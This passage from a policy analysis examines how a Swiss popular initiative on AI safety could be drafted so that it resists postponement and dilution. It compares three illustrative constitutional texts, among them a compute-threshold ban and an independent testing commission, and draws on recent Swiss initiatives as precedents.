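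Under the population text, the Federal Council could have adjusted the limit each year from 2050 by ordinance, but only by the surplus of births over deaths. The government could therefore have changed a constitutional number without being free to choose the new one. An AI article could similarly let an expert body lower a compute threshold in line with measured gains in efficiency. People could still dispute the measurement, but that dispute would be narrower than one about whether to have a threshold.

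Voters rejected the initiative on 14 June 2026, with 54.8% against it, according to ntv's *Schweizer lehnen strikte Einwohner-Obergrenze ab* (2026). SRF's *Initiative «Keine 10-Mio-Schweiz» gescheitert* reports that most cantons rejected it too. *Nachhaltigkeitsinitiative war den Stimmberechtigten zu extrem* (2026) attributes the defeat to scepticism about the proposed ceiling. The vote suggests that automatic consequences can reduce support, even when many voters share the underlying concern. It doesn't show that people reject every number in a constitution, because the initiative also threatened the EU agreements.

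### Expiry dates

*Nein zum F-35* (Association citoyen.ne.s NON aux F-35, 2026) prohibits the Confederation from buying F-35 fighter jets. This is one of the clearest prohibitions in any current initiative, because an official needs no expertise to tell whether an aircraft is an F-35. The initiative also changes the army's budget accordingly, and both rules lapse on 1 January 2040.

That precision also makes the ban narrow, because the government could immediately buy a different fighter. A ban on a named AI model would be even easier to avoid, because the developer could release a slightly altered version under a new name.

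The expiry date partly answers Jefferson's objection, since later voters don't have to win a double majority to get rid of the rule. It may also reassure people who support a limit now but doubt that it will make sense in 15 years. But opponents only have to wait for it to expire. Supporters would need a new initiative or a willing parliament to keep the rule, and AI companies could plan their investments around the date.

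A fixed end date also means that the longer an initiative takes, the shorter its protection lasts. The F-35 committee has until 28 October 2027 to collect signatures. If every later step took the full ordinary deadline, the vote could take place as late as February 2031, leaving the ban less than nine years to run. An AI article would be better off counting its term from the day of acceptance, as the nuclear moratorium did.

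A committee could also let only part of the article expire. For example, the duty to test dangerous models might be permanent, while a starting threshold would expire once experts had replaced it.

### Deadlines, fallback ordinances and minimum standards

Under the initiative on administrative spending, parliament would have until 1 January of the second year after the vote to pass implementing rules. If the rules were not in force by then, the Federal Council would have to issue an ordinance. Under the population initiative, the Federal Council would have acted first. It would have issued an ordinance within a year, and the ordinance would have applied until parliament's rules took effect.

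Having the government act first is safer for an AI article because companies would face some rules within a year, whatever parliament did. The executive-pay ordinance worked this way. Letting parliament act first respects its normal role but gives it time to pass a weak law just before the deadline.

In both initiatives, any implementing law from parliament would replace the ordinance. If an AI article instead kept the ordinance in force until parliament had enacted each duty it names, the article should also describe the main features of a test, such as a tester whom the developer doesn't choose. Otherwise a token testing scheme might be enough to replace the ordinance.

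The administrative spending initiative would also let parliament exceed the ceiling to deal with a serious disturbance of public order or security, but only if a majority of all members of each chamber agreed. A similar exception might not weaken a strict AI safety article, because parliament can already pass urgent acts with the same majorities. The exception could also set conditions that the general emergency power lacks, such as a maximum of 30 days and outside testing as soon as possible.

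A clause against lowering protection would forbid later changes that reduce the article's duties but allow changes that make them stricter. None of the current initiatives has such a clause. The nearest example is an initiative against overpopulation that voters rejected in November 2014. According to the Bundesversammlung's *Volksinitiative «Stopp der Überbevölkerung»* (2014), the Confederation could not have concluded treaties that violated the article or hindered measures suited to its aims. This would have limited the government's future choices on treaties, but not on statutes.

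An AI version could read: "Federal acts may extend these duties but may not reduce them." Article 190 would still require the courts to apply an act that reduced them, unless the AI article contained an exception. The sentence would therefore be useful mainly for challenging ordinances and for arguing against weak laws in political debate.

The clause could also cause disputes when a change makes a rule stricter in one respect and looser in another. People could argue for years about whether a bargain like New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act had reduced protection overall. The clause would be easier to apply if it protected each named duty separately.

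### Three versions of an AI article

The three texts below are illustrations, and no committee has proposed them. They are much shorter than a finished initiative would be.

**Version A: a mandate to legislate**

> The Confederation shall legislate to protect the population from serious harm caused by advanced artificial intelligence. It shall provide for risk assessment, independent testing and incident reporting.

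**Version B: a precise prohibition**

> 1. No one may use more than 10^26 computing operations to train an AI model in Switzerland, or offer people in Switzerland a model trained with more than that number.
> 2. Anyone who wilfully breaches paragraph 1 faces up to three years in prison or a fine.

**Version C: a fixed duty with adjustable limits**

> 1. No one may offer a new advanced AI model to people in Switzerland until an independent tester has found that it does not substantially increase the risk of mass death or of people losing control of AI.
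> 2. An expert commission, independent of the government and AI companies, decides which models are advanced, sets the tests and assigns the testers. It reviews its decisions at least once a year. Developers pay its costs.
> 3. Federal acts may extend these duties but may not reduce them.
> 4. Transitional provision: The Federal Council appoints the commission and issues the necessary rules within one year of the vote. These rules apply until a federal act containing every duty in paragraphs 1 and 2 is in force. Until the commission decides otherwise, models trained with more than 10^25 operations are advanced.

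| Problem | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement | Very exposed | Well protected | Well protected |
| Exceptions | Very exposed | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Weak enforcement | Very exposed | Exposed | Depends on the commission |
| Obsolescence | Well protected | Very exposed | Fairly well protected |
| Breach of unity of subject matter | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely, but more to check |

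Like the Internet Initiative, Version A leaves the real decisions to parliament. It has no deadline, so parliament could spend ten years on a bill. It names three duties, which is better than naming none, but a law could satisfy all of them by requiring only a short questionnaire and a test that the developer designs. The text would not go out of date, because it contains almost no specifics.

Version B would probably be clear enough for a criminal court to apply without an implementing law, so parliament could not postpone the ban by doing nothing. If parliament passed a statute exempting, say, defence research, the conflict with the constitution would be obvious, but the courts would still have to apply the exemption. The main weakness is the numerical threshold, which no Swiss authority could lower. Judging by Kaplan's disclosure, version B would already miss most of the Claude models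 of 2026.

Enforcement would be difficult too. A prosecutor in Zurich can't tell from a finished model how many operations were used to train it, and the developer's records might be in California. Version B gives nobody the task of inspecting data centres or the power to demand training records, so enforcement would depend largely on companies being honest about their numbers.

Under version C, delay would hurt developers more than the campaign. If the Federal Council failed to appoint the commission on time, no approved tester would exist and nobody could lawfully offer a new advanced model. Companies would then press the government to appoint the commission, but they would also press parliament to suspend the article through an urgent act. They might well succeed if Swiss businesses were cut off from new models that their foreign competitors could use. A committee could reduce this risk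 by letting the Federal Council recognise foreign testers during the first year.

The word "new" in paragraph 1 reflects the nuclear votes, in which people preferred stopping future plants to closing existing ones. This wording also gives companies a reason to release as many models as possible before the vote. The article could apply retroactively, as the moor initiative did, for example to every model released after the committee submitted its signatures. But users might then lose a tool they had relied on for years.

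The commission could change its definition of an advanced model in weeks, which protects version C if dangerous models come to need less computing power. But if the danger came from many ordinary models working together as agents, a duty to test each "model" might not cover it. The term "AI system" would be broader, though it would lead to more argument about where one system ends and another begins.

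Much would depend on who sits on the commission. A Federal Council that disliked the article could appoint members who thought the risks exaggerated, and they could set tests that every model passed. Fees from developers protect the commission's budget from parliament but could make it reluctant to drive away the companies that fund it. A longer article could exclude people with recent financial ties to AI companies, require the commission to publish its reasons, and let associations challenge its decisions in court, as the environmental association Helvetia Nostra did with second homes.

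Critics would also object that unelected experts would be making law. Switzerland has a precedent for giving experts such power, since its constitution makes the Swiss National Bank independent in setting monetary policy. The precedent is imperfect because economists have studied inflation for much longer than anyone has tested advanced AI. Version C partly addresses this objection by fixing the purpose in the constitution and letting the commission decide only how to apply it.

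In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposal for a similar commission in California. The proposal never reached the ballot, so it doesn't show whether voters would accept one.

All three versions would probably meet the requirement of unity of subject matter, because every part serves the same purpose of preventing serious harm from AI. Version C has more parts, but the commission, the fees and the transitional rules all help carry out one duty. An exception to Article 190 limited to this duty would probably be acceptable too. Repealing Article 190 altogether would affect every federal statute and give parliament a good argument for declaring the initiative invalid.

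Version C has the best chance of keeping its force, but it is the longest and the easiest to attack in a campaign. Opponents could criticise the experts, the fees, the ban on untested models and the transitional threshold separately. A committee that wanted a simpler text could leave out the clause on federal acts, since courts could not enforce it against parliament. It should keep the one-year deadline and the transitional threshold. Without the deadline, the government could leave the commission unappointed, and without the threshold, courts would have no definition of an advanced model to apply.
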